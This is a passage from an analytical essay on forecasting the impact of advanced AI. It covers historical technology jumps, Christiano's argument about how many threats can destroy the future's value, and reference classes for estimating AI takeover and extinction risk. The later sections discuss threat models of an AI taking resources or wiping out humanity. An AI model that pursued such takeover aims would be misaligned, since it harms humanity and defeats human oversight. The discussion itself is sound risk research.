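The jump in explosives is much harder to explain away. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of that explosive. It rose from about 0.5 for early gunpowder to about 1.85 for the best chemical explosive in 1942, or one doubling every six hundred years. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki in 1945, had a relative effectiveness of about 4,500, more than eleven further doublings. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* therefore puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Fitting a straight line to the earlier trend instead gives 3.8 million years, and an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder still gives more than three thousand. If anything, the comparison understates the change, because the nuclear figure uses the weight of the whole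 bomb, while the others use the weight of the explosive alone.

The jump in explosive power most likely had a physical cause. Older explosives released chemical energy. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that materials typically store about a hundred thousand times as much nuclear energy as chemical energy per kilogram, with a wide gap between the richest chemical source and the poorest nuclear one. Engineers had no energy source in between, so they could not have crossed the gap gradually. Grace later added that the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the project that developed the bomb, probably far more than anyone had spent on explosives before, and that by the time physicists understood such a bomb was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale.

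One commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an online post, objected that nobody could have foreseen the jump in explosive power by "drawing lines through the rate of improvement of explosive yields", and that nobody would have thought of drawing that line beforehand. This seems right for nuclear weapons. A chart of explosives up to 1942 would not have shown that the atomic bomb was three years away, but a physicist who knew how much energy a nucleus held had good reason to expect something enormous if anyone managed to release it. The objection is weaker as an argument against studying history at all, because knowing that such a jump has happened is useful even to someone who couldn't have predicted it from the trend.

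By the researchers' estimates, the first nuclear bombs were no cheaper than conventional explosives for the same explosive power, and may have been much more expensive. In 2014 dollars, an explosion equivalent to one ton of TNT cost about $5,600 with ammonium nitrate and about $10,500 with TNT itself. With the first nine nuclear bombs, it cost about $16,800 counting only the cost of each additional bomb, or $111,000 including the whole development programme. The cost fell only much later, to perhaps $400 per ton for a set of American weapons planned in 2013.

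The evidence for this is thin. The figure of $25 million per bomb, before adjusting for inflation, comes from a conversation between an admiral and the pilot of the Nagasaki mission just before take-off. The figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the raw material, not the rest of the bomb, so they probably make conventional weapons look cheaper than they were. Cost per ton of explosive also omits delivery, which may have mattered most. Fat Man was equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT, and the aeroplane that carried it could lift about ten tons of ordinary bombs, so delivering the same explosive power with conventional bombs would have taken about 2,000 flights. The measure therefore understates how much nuclear weapons changed war.

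Few people doubt that nuclear weapons had a very large impact on war and diplomacy. They are the clearest case in the study of a technology that jumped on a measure and also changed the world. The jump may not be the reason for that impact, however, and nuclear power, which uses the same physics, offers a comparison.

### Nuclear power

A kilogram of reactor fuel yields roughly a hundred thousand times as much heat as a kilogram of coal. Nuclear power was therefore at least as great a leap as the bomb, measured by energy per kilogram of fuel. None of the 21 areas in AI Impacts' study covers nuclear power, so the study doesn't estimate how many years of progress the leap represented. AI Impacts does mention that nuclear fuel might one day bring a dramatic jump in the density of stored energy, "though arguably not in the cost-effectiveness".

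In the 1950s many people expected much more than that. In 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that atomic energy could bring abundant electricity to parts of the world that lacked it. The following year Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, said that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter" in their homes. He also expected long lives and an end to famine. Historians disagree about whether he meant that the electricity would come from the fission reactors that engineers were then building or from fusion, which still isn't a commercial source of power.

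Nuclear power became an important source of electricity. Its share of the world's supply peaked at a little over 17 per cent in the mid-1990s and is now about 9 per cent. Reactors produce somewhat more electricity today than they did then, but total generation has more than doubled, with most of the growth coming from other sources. France built most of its reactors within about two decades, and they supply around two-thirds of its electricity. By most standards, nuclear power is a useful technology with a moderate impact, but it has fallen short of the forecasts.

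The simplest explanation is that the jump was in fuel, which made up only a small share of the cost of electricity. A nuclear power station is expensive to build and comparatively cheap to run, so even free fuel would not have made the electricity free. The turbines, the cables and most of the concrete cost as much as before, and the reactor needed shielding, cooling and safety systems that a coal furnace did not.

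This explains why electricity did not become free, but not why construction became more expensive in many countries. Some people blame regulation, especially after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. They argue that new safety rules forced builders to change designs during construction, and that long delays added interest costs. Public opposition grew after both accidents, and again after Fukushima in 2011. But American utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity had slowed after the oil crisis of 1973, interest rates were high, and many American reactors were one-off designs, so builders could learn little from one to the next. Later, cheap natural gas made new reactors harder to justify. Standard designs seem to have helped in South Korea, where construction costs fell, but costs rose in France even though a single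 state-owned company ordered the reactors and repeated a few designs.

These explanations are compatible, and their relative importance probably differs from country to country. None of them concerns the energy in a uranium nucleus, so a forecast of nuclear power's impact based on that property alone would have been wrong, even though the energy was extraordinary and correctly measured. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power both relied on the same jump in energy per kilogram. It changed war more than electricity supply because a weapon's weight had severely limited how much damage one aircraft could do, while the weight of coal had been a much smaller limit on how much electricity people could afford.

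### The cotton gin and penicillin

By contrast, Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have had a large impact without much of a jump in technology. According to *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, historians usually credit the gin with starting the American cotton boom, and with it the internal slave trade and the seizure of Indigenous land, although very few have studied the machine itself. American cotton exports rose from less than 150,000 pounds before the gin to more than 18 million by the turn of the century, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin*.

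AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* nevertheless estimates that the gin put the amount of cotton cleaned per worker per day only 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend. The best earlier gin, Joseph Eve's of 1788, cleaned about 125 pounds, and an improved version of Whitney's cleaned about 333 pounds in 1795. But output per worker had already been growing by more than 3 per cent a year since the foot-powered gin of 1747, so the increase amounted to about 30 years of progress in seven years. The foot gin and Eve's gin each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, probably because so few records survive from before them.

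Other evidence supports this. Some planters went on using foot gins for at least sixty years after Whitney invented his gin in 1793, which suggests that his machine was not far better for every purpose. The new gin damaged the fibre, and textile makers complained. But most plantations had one within five years, and it could handle short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow inland but harder to clean. Still, American cotton production was already rising steeply before 1793 and continued on much the same path afterwards. The historian Angela Lakwete, whose book on the gin supplied many of the researchers' figures, also stresses continuity.

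The production figures are weaker evidence against a large impact than they first appear, because fast growth does not continue by itself. If planters were running out of land suited to long-staple cotton, production might have levelled off in the 1790s without a machine for short-staple cotton. In that case, the gin would have been essential to the growth even though it did not visibly change the trend. Nobody can tell from a smooth curve how many inventions kept it going. The researchers allow for something like this when they say other bottlenecks may have hidden the gin's effect.

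Penicillin's absence is even more surprising. The researchers tested its effect on syphilis, a major early use of the drug, by looking at American deaths from 1916 to 2015 and cases from 1941 to 2008. Both fell steeply, but neither showed a jump equal to ten years of earlier progress. Grace reports that deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. There was already an effective treatment, and penicillin does not seem to have cured many more of the people who took it. But it was much less unpleasant to take, so more patients accepted treatment. Even this improvement may not have been a jump, because treatment had been getting better so quickly. Not long before, doctors had still been giving patients mercury, and some had deliberately infected them with malaria to produce a fever.

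This finding applies only to syphilis. Penicillin also treats pneumonia, infected wounds and many other conditions, some of which may have had no tolerable treatment before it. Still, penicillin's reputation would have led most people to expect a jump in at least one of these figures. Grace concluded more generally that fame and discontinuity were neither very closely connected nor entirely disconnected, though she had not checked this systematically.

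### Where jumps tend to occur

Many of the other large jumps were on measures that mattered to few people. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years, until its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables. The Paris Gun, which the Germans used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired its shells more than 42 kilometres into the air. But the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The engineers had probably given up accuracy and power to get range.

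AI Impacts sorted its measures into three types, which makes this pattern clearer. Some describe a product feature that is good to have but isn't the main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Others describe performance, which is closer to the purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 feature measures averaged 4.6 jumps each, two of them large. The six performance measures averaged 0.3 jumps each, none of them large. Three measures of overall value, which also took account of costs, had no jumps, but overall value was hard to measure and the researchers may have missed some.

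A plausible reason is that engineers can improve one feature greatly by sacrificing others, whereas a measure of overall value would include both the sacrifice and the parts that did not improve, as with nuclear power. Competition may add to the effect, since many people work on what customers pay for and tend to find the easy improvements early. But the sample is small and people suggested most of the cases because they looked dramatic, so the difference could partly reflect which measures are easy to notice and find figures for.

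Some jumps came from crossing a threshold. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. It was an enormous advance for short messages, but the cable failed after about a month, and it was eight years before another one worked. Aeroplanes gradually became faster after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way. By 1919 they could, and they were already about four times as fast as the best liners. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to reach the other side at all. Grace argues that someone watching rockets improve faster than aeroplanes could have predicted the jump. Rohin Shah expected a sudden rise in the number of tasks at which AI beats people, and this too would come from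 steady progress crossing a threshold.

### How common jumps are

About 32 per cent of the trends in the AI Impacts study had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps, so it offers its results as "a loose upper bound" for similar trends, not as an estimate of how often technologies jump. Even this bound could be too low, because the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

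One could also fairly cite the study to show either that large jumps are rare or that they contribute considerably to progress, depending on what one counts. In an average trend, the chance of a large, robust jump in any given year was about 0.1 per cent. About 1.4 per cent of new records were jumps of this kind, but they accounted for about 14 per cent of all progress. One reader remembered the study for two years as having found almost no large jumps, and was surprised on rereading it to see how many there were. Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common".

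Two of the trends were in AI, and neither had a substantial jump. The rating of the best chess program rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, but there were just two earlier years of results to compare it with. Both measures are narrow and end before today's language models, so they provide very little evidence about advanced AI.

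A commenter in an online debate about AI progress tried to avoid hand-picking cases by going through the histories of about fifty technologies, including aviation, ceramics, hearing aids and roller coasters. The commenter judged whether each history plausibly contained a discontinuity and whether it was small, medium or big. The commenter counted big discontinuities in twelve technologies, or about 24 per cent, although the transistor was only a "maybe". This was much higher than the 5 per cent that other people in the debate had been using.

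The list is broader than AI Impacts' set of trends, but the judgements behind it are much rougher. The commenter did not fit a trend to any figures, so "big" has no fixed meaning and need not correspond to a century of progress. Some entries mark an invention's first appearance, others a fall in price, and others a wartime burst of spending. The entry on nuclear history includes the atomic and hydrogen bombs but no power stations. Another reader disputed the claim that printing jumped because Europeans had applied Chinese methods to a simpler alphabet, and the commenter conceded that this explanation was probably wrong. For the transistor, someone pointed to data from the economist William Nordhaus in which computing power per dollar grew at almost the same rate before and after the type of transistor in question was invented. Technologies with a written history are also more likely to be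 ones that mattered, and the commenter described the sample only as "random enough".

Another participant thought 24 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history, but a poor guide to whether one will happen just as AI reaches the human level. Grace had made the same point about particular levels of progress. In her data, nearly a third of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point, but only about one in a thousand had one in a typical year. The participant also thought researchers had probably found most of the easy gains after sixty years of work on AI, and could not name anything in AI comparable to the energy in an atomic nucleus. The participant suspected that the real disagreement was over whether AI has anything comparable, because some people believe general intelligence is as different from what current neural networks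 do as a nuclear reaction is from a chemical one.

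## The argument that few things can destroy much of the future's value

In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts about the risks of AI, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that very few things can each destroy 10 per cent of the future's expected value, because otherwise there would be no value left in the end. Before anyone looks at the details of AI, the probability that it is one of those few things should therefore be low. Unlike counts of past inventions or sudden jumps, this argument doesn't depend on which cases somebody happened to record.

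Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A threat with a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation therefore reduces the future's expected value by 10 per cent, and so does a threat that is certain to make every later century a tenth worse. In Christiano's argument, the two are equally bad.

### How many such threats there could be

If *n* threats each remove 10 per cent of whatever value the others leave, then

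fraction of value left = 0.9^*n*

Christiano imagined 100 threats of this size. He first guessed that they would leave about a thousandth of the value, then guessed a smaller figure. They would leave about 1 part in 38,000. Seven would leave less than half of the value, and 22 would leave less than a tenth, so someone who is sure that at least a tenth will remain can believe in at most 21 such threats.

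This limits the number of threats, but a prior probability also depends on the number of candidates. If 1,000 things might plausibly threaten the future and at most 21 of them can be this bad, the prior for each is at most about 2 per cent. If there are only 50 candidates, it could be as high as 42 per cent. There is no agreed list of candidates, which could include every new chemical and gadget or only AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war. The same difficulty arises in deciding what counts as one technology.

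The formula also assumes that the threats act separately. Suppose instead that each of three threats is certain to destroy everything unless somebody prevents it. Preventing only one would gain nothing, because the other two would still destroy everything. If a threat's effect is measured by how much preventing it alone would gain, none of the three reduces the future's value, although together they reduce it to zero. So the future could be bleak even if no single thing reduces its value by 10 per cent on this measure.

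### From the prior to Christiano's estimate

Christiano used the low prior only as a starting point. His second reason for optimism was that people who build an AI will probably build it to try to do what they want. He then considered the arguments for pessimism, and thought the odds were about two to one that there was a real problem.

Even then, he saw several more chances to avoid disaster, which he called "saving throws", a term from games in which a player rolls dice to escape harm. People might cope with the problem just by trying, work out a solution on paper in advance, or decide not to build an AI that would destroy everything they value. If, for illustration, each of these had an even chance of working, independently of the others, the probability of disaster would be 2/3 × (1/2)³, or about 8 per cent. Christiano pointed out that they are not really independent, because people incompetent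 enough to fail at solving the problem are also more likely to fail at coordinating. But partial success at all three might together be enough. He also thought that an AI with the wrong aims might turn out not to be so bad, though he gave this less weight.

His final estimate was that the future is 10 per cent worse in expectation because people may fail to make AI that tries to do what they want. He called the number made up, and it left out most other worries about AI. Still, he said that "10% is a lot". He had started from the view that very few things can reduce the future's value by that much, and he concluded that AI is one of them.

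### Why assume that much value remains?

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, came across the argument in Rohin Shah's summary of the interview. He checked the transcript and still did not see why he should accept it. As he restated it, everyone agrees that the future has considerable expected value, so large losses must be improbable. But someone who believes in 100 serious threats can reject that premise and hold, without contradiction, that very little value is left. Turner thought there were good outside-view arguments for a less bleak future, but Christiano had not used them.

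Another reader imagined ten death stars, each of which would remove 90 per cent of the Earth's expected value. The first would cut it from 100 to 10, the second from 10 to 1, and so on. All ten would leave one ten-billionth of the original value, so it is not strictly true that many large threats would leave nothing.

This matters if the future could be very large. Suppose that without any threats it would contain 10^16 people. Christiano's 100 threats would still leave an expected 270 billion people, more than have ever lived. Someone can therefore believe that the future is enormously valuable and also that threats have removed nearly all of the value it might have had. To put a limit on how many threats there can be, Christiano needs the premise that a large fraction of the possible value remains, which is much harder to know than that the future matters.

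### Robust and fragile worlds

One reply to Turner, which Richard Ngo seems to have read as Christiano's own position, starts from uncertainty about what kind of world we live in. It could be "fragile", with 100 things that each cut its value by 10 per cent, or "robust", with no such problem. In the reply, robust worlds have 10,000 times as much value as fragile ones, a round figure lower than the formula above gives, which is about 38,000. Robust worlds then contain nearly all the expected value, unless we are extremely confident that our world is fragile or fragile worlds start with far more value.

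Let *p* be the probability that our world is robust, and let a robust world have a value of 1. Then

robust share of expected value = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.000027)

The robust world has 99.997 per cent of the expected value even when the probability that we live in it is one half. The table shows how far a world's share of expected value can differ from its probability, assuming that each threat in a fragile world has an independent one-in-ten chance of destroying everything.

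| Probability that our world is robust | Chance that the future survives | Robust share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.997% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.013% | 79% |

Even someone who is 99 per cent sure of catastrophe should therefore find almost all the expected value in the robust world. The chance of survival falls from 50 per cent in the first row to 1 per cent in the third, but that world's share of the expected value hardly changes. So a high share is not evidence that catastrophe is unlikely.

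Rafael Harth, a commenter in the same discussion, objected that the reply is about where value comes from rather than what is probable. Another commenter illustrated the objection with a person falling from a 90-storey building. Most of that person's expected value lies in worlds where a net happens to be below, although nearly all worlds have no net. It makes sense to steer towards a possible net, but not to expect to land in it. The commenter accepted the decision theory but found it "a lot less comforting than the interview made it sound".

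Ngo accepted Christiano's argument but thought that the summaries were misleading. He wanted them to make clear that Christiano meant "value-conditioned probabilities", which are probabilities weighted by how much value each world contains. One participant disliked even that phrase because "probability" already has a different meaning. The objection is reasonable, because the weights add up to 100 per cent, as probabilities do, but nobody could use them to set a fair price for insurance against catastrophe. Shah edited his summary to link to a comment but kept the original statement that the prior for any particular thing having such an impact "should be quite low".

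Harth also doubted that our survival so far is strong evidence that the world is robust. If most of the threats in a fragile world come from technologies that are still emerging, fragile and robust worlds will look much alike today, and people in both will have survived so far. This weakens the most obvious outside-view argument for a valuable future, which is that humanity has survived everything up to now. That record is good evidence about asteroids and other old dangers, but much poorer evidence about dangers that no earlier generation faced. This matters for Christiano's argument because, although its arithmetic requires no data, it assumes that much of the future's value remains, and the historical record is one of the few places to look for evidence of that.

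Harth's other objection was that the calculation seemed to assume a mixture of robust and fragile worlds, when perhaps nearly all worlds are of one kind and we do not know which. Shah replied that if there is a 50 per cent chance that 99.99 per cent of worlds are robust, and a 50 per cent chance that 99.99 per cent are fragile, most of the expected value still comes from the first possibility. Harth conceded the point. Another commenter, Wei Dai, suspected that the kind of uncertainty does matter, but wasn't sure how. One difference is that in a mixture some worlds are almost certain to go well, whereas in Shah's example nearly all of them might fail together. A person who dislikes risk might therefore prefer the mixture, even though the average is the same.

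### Where effort is useful

The reply to Turner is more convincing as practical advice. Ngo thought it reasonable to plan as if the world were robust, because fragile worlds are much more likely to end whatever anyone does. The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar point about the idea that the future's value is the product of a great many factors. If it is, fixing one factor would help less than it might seem, because many others would still be wrong and the result would still be an extreme failure.

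Removing one of Christiano's 100 threats raises the remaining fraction of the future's value from about 0.0000266 to 0.0000295, a gain of 3 millionths. If there were only one such threat, removing it would gain a tenth of the future's value, about 34,000 times as much.

As a commenter called Ofer pointed out, this advice depends on what "robust" means. If robust worlds turn out well whatever people do, effort makes no difference there, and people should act as if their world were fragile. Ofer also described a world with one very risky thing, which will destroy 10 per cent of the future's value if civilisation takes it seriously and 90 per cent if it doesn't. Taking it seriously would save 80 per cent of the future's value, so even a modest probability of living in such a world could outweigh everything else. It is therefore most useful to plan for worlds with a few serious threats that people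 can do something about.

The argument does not show which threats are the serious ones. For someone who already has reason to worry about AI, it strengthens the case for working on that risk, because fewer other threats could destroy the value the work saved. Christiano thought such work was worthwhile. He guessed that it might cut the loss from 10 per cent of the future's value to 5 per cent, and that one more person could contribute a thousandth of that improvement. He described that contribution as "a good deal", and it comes to 1 part in 20,000 of the future's value.

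People can plan this way without being optimistic. In *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, the writer describes selling OpenAI shares in 2025 with their spouse, partly because the writer guessed that if the couple were still alive in 2040 to enjoy the money, the shares would probably be worthless. The writer does not conclude that survival is likely, and still thinks the overall odds should affect how much effort people put into changing the future.

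### A limit on harm, not on impact

Even if Christiano's prior is right, it applies only to losses. There is no similar mathematical limit on how many things can improve the future. A hundred inventions could each raise its value by 10 per cent, which would multiply it by about 14,000. AI could do most of the world's work and make people many times richer without reducing the future's value. It could also cause years of unemployment and political turmoil that mattered greatly to the people who lived through them but hardly affected later centuries.

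Christiano did not expect AI to have a small impact. According to AI Impacts' summary, he aims to leave "the next generation of intelligences" in at least as good a position as humans were in when building them. According to Shah, Christiano expects those intelligences to be better informed and more intelligent than people.

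## Which class of past events advanced AI belongs to

Advanced AI is a technology, but it may also be a general-purpose technology, the start of a new kind of economy, the arrival of something more capable than people, or one of the many things that people have said might wipe out humanity. All of these descriptions could be true at once. The share of past events that had an enormous impact is close to zero for some of them and 100 per cent for at least one, so anyone who starts from a base rate has to decide which description to use.

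### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it affects ordinary cases. Suppose an insurer wants to know the probability that a fifty-year-old woman who smokes and swims every day will die within ten years. Suppose also that the probability is 5 per cent among all people her age, 10 per cent among smokers her age, and 3 per cent among daily swimmers her age. She belongs to all three classes, and all three figures are accurate.

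The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. The insurer should therefore look for fifty-year-old smokers who swim daily. If the files contain only four of them, their death rate means very little, and the insurer must return to a broader class. Reichenbach's advice does not settle whether to use smokers or swimmers, because neither group contains the other. Adding more detail shrinks the class further, until it contains only this woman. Its death rate will then turn out to be either 0 or 100 per cent, which is what the insurer is trying to predict.

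Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this difficulty affects the rivals of Reichenbach's idea of probability as well. If a probability is just a person's degree of belief, nobody has to choose a class, but the theory gives no advice about what to believe. To give advice, it would have to settle which facts to go by, which is the same problem. Hájek proposed that a probability is always relative to some condition, so "the probability that she will die" is incomplete until somebody adds "given that she smokes" or "given that she swims". This removes the puzzle about which figure is the true one, but the insurer still has to choose one to set a premium.

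Reichenbach's advice is hard to apply to AI because the narrow classes contain too few cases. No past technology could do most of the cognitive work that people do, so the narrowest class is empty. A broader class is general-purpose technologies, and the longest well-known list of them has about two dozen entries. Suppose that six out of 24 transformed the economy. Even if the 24 were random draws, which they are not, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 12 to 45 per cent. The class of all inventions has millions of members and would give a much more precise figure, but few of them resemble advanced AI in any relevant way.

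### What the candidate classes imply

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, his 2023 survey of such classes, collected dozens of past rates that could serve as starting points for superhuman AI. He was interested in human extinction and in how much of the world's resources such an AI might control. These are some of his figures for the first fifty years:

| Class | Outcome | Lowest and highest estimates | Weighted average |
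|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | Transformation of the world | 1.3% to 17.8% | 13.7% |
| Inventions that might have seemed threatening | Human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | Extinction of other species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of resources taken | almost 0 to 50% | 6.0% |
| Known threats to humanity | Human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
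| Governments and companies | Share of resources controlled | 4.7% to 50% | 20% |
| Consumer products | Serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |

The figures for major inventions are the closest to the base-rate argument. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and counted those that changed the world about as much as writing or the industrial revolution did. If *k* out of *n* inventions had that effect, he estimated the rate as

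rate = (*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1)

This keeps the estimate above zero even when *k* is zero. The estimate was 1.3 per cent for historic inventions in general and 17.8 per cent, about fourteen times as high, for those that Freitas-Groff thought might have looked transformative in advance. The higher figure seems fairer for advanced AI, which certainly looks transformative in advance. But he already knew how each invention had turned out when he judged how it would have looked beforehand. It is easy to forget that a failed technology once seemed promising, and leaving out such failures makes the estimated rate too high.

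No invention has wiped out humanity, so for extinction *k* is zero and the result depends entirely on *n*. Freitas-Groff's figures correspond to either nine broad categories of threatening invention, which give a rate of 5 per cent, or 81 separate inventions, which give 0.6 per cent. He thought such estimates should perhaps be treated as upper bounds, because the formula starts from even odds and ignores how long humanity has survived. The record of inventions alone rules out very little. Even if each of the nine categories had carried a 40 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would have survived all nine about one time in a hundred.

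Hanson has proposed a much smaller class of events, those that changed how fast the whole economy grows. He estimates that the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry took hold. Farming made growth almost 300 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. If AI sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

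Two cases are a tiny sample, but the way they were selected is a worse problem for estimating a base rate. The class includes only changes that sped up growth, so every member had an enormous impact by definition. We can use it to guess how large and how fast another such change would be, but not whether AI will cause one. To estimate that, we would also have to count the innovations that might have changed the growth rate and didn't, which would mean returning to a much broader class.

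People who fear advanced AI often compare it to the arrival of humans among the other animals. Freitas-Groff gave this class the most weight, reasoning that most arguments for the danger of AI are about intelligence in general and so should also apply to intelligent animals. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven have caused no extinctions. The base rate is therefore about 50 per cent for humans alone, 6 per cent averaged across the great apes, and 0.1 per cent averaged across the 450 or so species of primate.

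It is also unclear whether to compare AI with past events over the same number of years or the same number of computations. Humans took more than fifty years to kill off half the megafauna, but an AI might do as much thinking in fifty years as humanity did in thousands. If the comparison is by years, the extinctions that humans caused happened too late to count. Freitas-Groff gave the two comparisons equal weight.

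An obvious objection is that humans killed other animals by hunting them and spreading disease, which an AI might have no reason to do. Freitas-Groff replied that these are particular ways of using an ecosystem without regard for the other species in it, and that an AI could do the same in its own ways. He accepted that the comparison might still be too pessimistic because people get to design the AI. He also cited researcher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees have never controlled what happens to mice, despite being much more intelligent. If so, greater intelligence is not enough by itself, and the useful class would be species with whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack, of which humans are the only living example.

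The lowest figures come from known threats such as asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Freitas-Groff includes them because the case that AI is dangerous, like the case for these threats, rests largely on argument, and because killing every last person is hard whatever the cause. He thinks the figures are too low mainly because an asteroid has no goals, whereas an AI might go after the survivors. These figures are also estimates rather than observed frequencies, so a forecaster who uses this class is relying on other people's inside views. For example, no biological attack has ever killed everyone, so researchers fitted a curve to much smaller attacks and extended it.

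Freitas-Groff thought most of the remaining classes much less informative. Governments and companies can do things that no individual can, but they consist of people, so it is hard to separate their resources from those of individuals. Product recalls are well recorded, but faulty cars are very different from the end of humanity. The whole exercise is rough, as he said. His average estimate of AI's future share of the economy, 30.5 per cent, is below his lowest estimate, 34.3 per cent, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

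### A starting estimate for when AI arrives

Forecasting the impact of advanced AI by a certain date also requires estimating how likely it is to exist by then, and past technologies can provide a starting point for that too. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson takes the position of someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into it and that nobody has yet succeeded. He defines success as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

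He treated each year of research as a trial that might succeed. Suppose that the chance of success in the first year was 1/*N*, and that *n* years have passed without success. With his usual settings,

chance of success within the next *m* years = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases where nothing is known in advance, which is equivalent to setting *N* to 2. After 64 years of failure, it gives a 20 per cent chance of success between 2020 and 2036. Davidson rejected the rule because it would have given researchers in 1956 a 91 per cent chance of success within ten years, although ambitious projects usually take far longer.

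Davidson used reference classes to find a better value for *N*. One consisted of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and another of technologies that transformed work and society. He concluded that the chance in the first year was probably between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives a 4 per cent chance by 2036. This rises to 8 per cent if the trials are increases in the total work that researchers have done, and to 15 per cent if they are increases in the computing power behind the largest AI systems, since both were growing quickly. After weighing these versions and allowing a 10 per cent initial chance that such AI is impossible, he estimated the chance by 2036 at 8 per cent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 per cent.

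Davidson said he set the weights by intuition. He also found that the first-year chance affected the answer more than anything else and was the hardest input to estimate. A reader of *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, an explanation of the method, called the method useless, arguing that research has no clear-cut "first trial" whose odds anyone could estimate. Davidson's defence was that nobody needs to believe in the trials, which are just a convenient way to spread probability over time. He argued that another way of spreading it would give similar answers from similar inputs.

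The method leaves out progress in AI by design, which is harder to accept now than it was in 2021. With *N* at 300, the chance of success in the following year was 1 in 364 at the start of 2020 and is 1 in 370 six years later. The chance falls slightly with every year of failure, however much AI improves. Davidson listed this as a weakness and meant his figure as a starting point, so the figure is a poor reason to reject a forecast based on what AI can already do.

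### The dispute over the outside view

In 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, debated whether a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Yudkowsky reasoned from what might happen once a mind could redesign itself. Hanson replied that when nobody can check the result, people should prefer ideas already tested on many past cases, such as economists' ideas about growth and innovation, to new ones devised for AI alone. His position still allowed for drastic change, since his own class of growth changes implied an economy that doubles in weeks or months.

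Yudkowsky called the outside view a "conversation-halter" in a later essay. He accepted that it works for problems such as predicting when students will finish their essays, where the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other. He objected to people who name a class, announce its base rate and treat any talk of how AI differs as the bias that the outside view was supposed to cure. Freitas-Groff agreed that a class should begin a discussion rather than end it, but he thought Yudkowsky was mostly objecting to a misuse of the outside view. He pointed out that good forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it, and that a base rate often feels wrong even when it turns out to be accurate. The feeling that AI is special is therefore weak evidence that it is, though Yudkowsky's objection still applies to anyone who refuses to consider the reasons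 behind that feeling.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, objected to the term "outside view". In a 2021 essay, he listed many different things that people call by that name, including counting cases in a reference class, extending a trend, drawing an analogy, deferring to experts and distrusting claims that sound strange. He argued that studies of forecasting support the use of reference classes, but that people use the term to give the same credibility to methods that nobody has tested in the same way. He wanted them to drop the term and name the method. Freitas-Groff's examples of good reference-class work support Kokotajlo's point, since they include a projection of economic growth from past growth, biology-based estimates of how much computing AI will need, and Davidson's trials. These may all be worth doing, but the success of one is little evidence for the others.

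People who rely on counting past cases can still disagree endlessly about which cases to count. One person says that most technologies change little, another answers that more capable species have wiped out less capable ones, and the first replies that people have always predicted the end of the world. Critics call this "reference class tennis". The discussion post *By what metric do you judge a reference class* explains that anything has an indefinite number of properties, so one can nearly always find a class that gives the desired result. Its author offered $100 to anyone who could solve this problem before 2022.

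Freitas-Groff thought this objection was informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of their rates gives some idea of what is reasonable. The choice of class also shows what an estimate depends on. In his survey, people who worry a great deal about extinction have to rely on what humans did to other animals. Knowing this, they can argue about megafauna and great apes instead of exchanging numbers.

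### Averaging, weighting and choosing in advance

If no class is clearly right, one can average over several. Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean across his classes gave a 3.75 per cent chance of extinction within fifty years. His geometric mean, for which he multiplied the odds together and took a root, gave 0.032 per cent. The two means differ greatly whenever the classes differ by large factors. For example, rates of 10 per cent and 0.001 per cent have an arithmetic mean of 5 per cent but a geometric mean of about 0.1 per cent.

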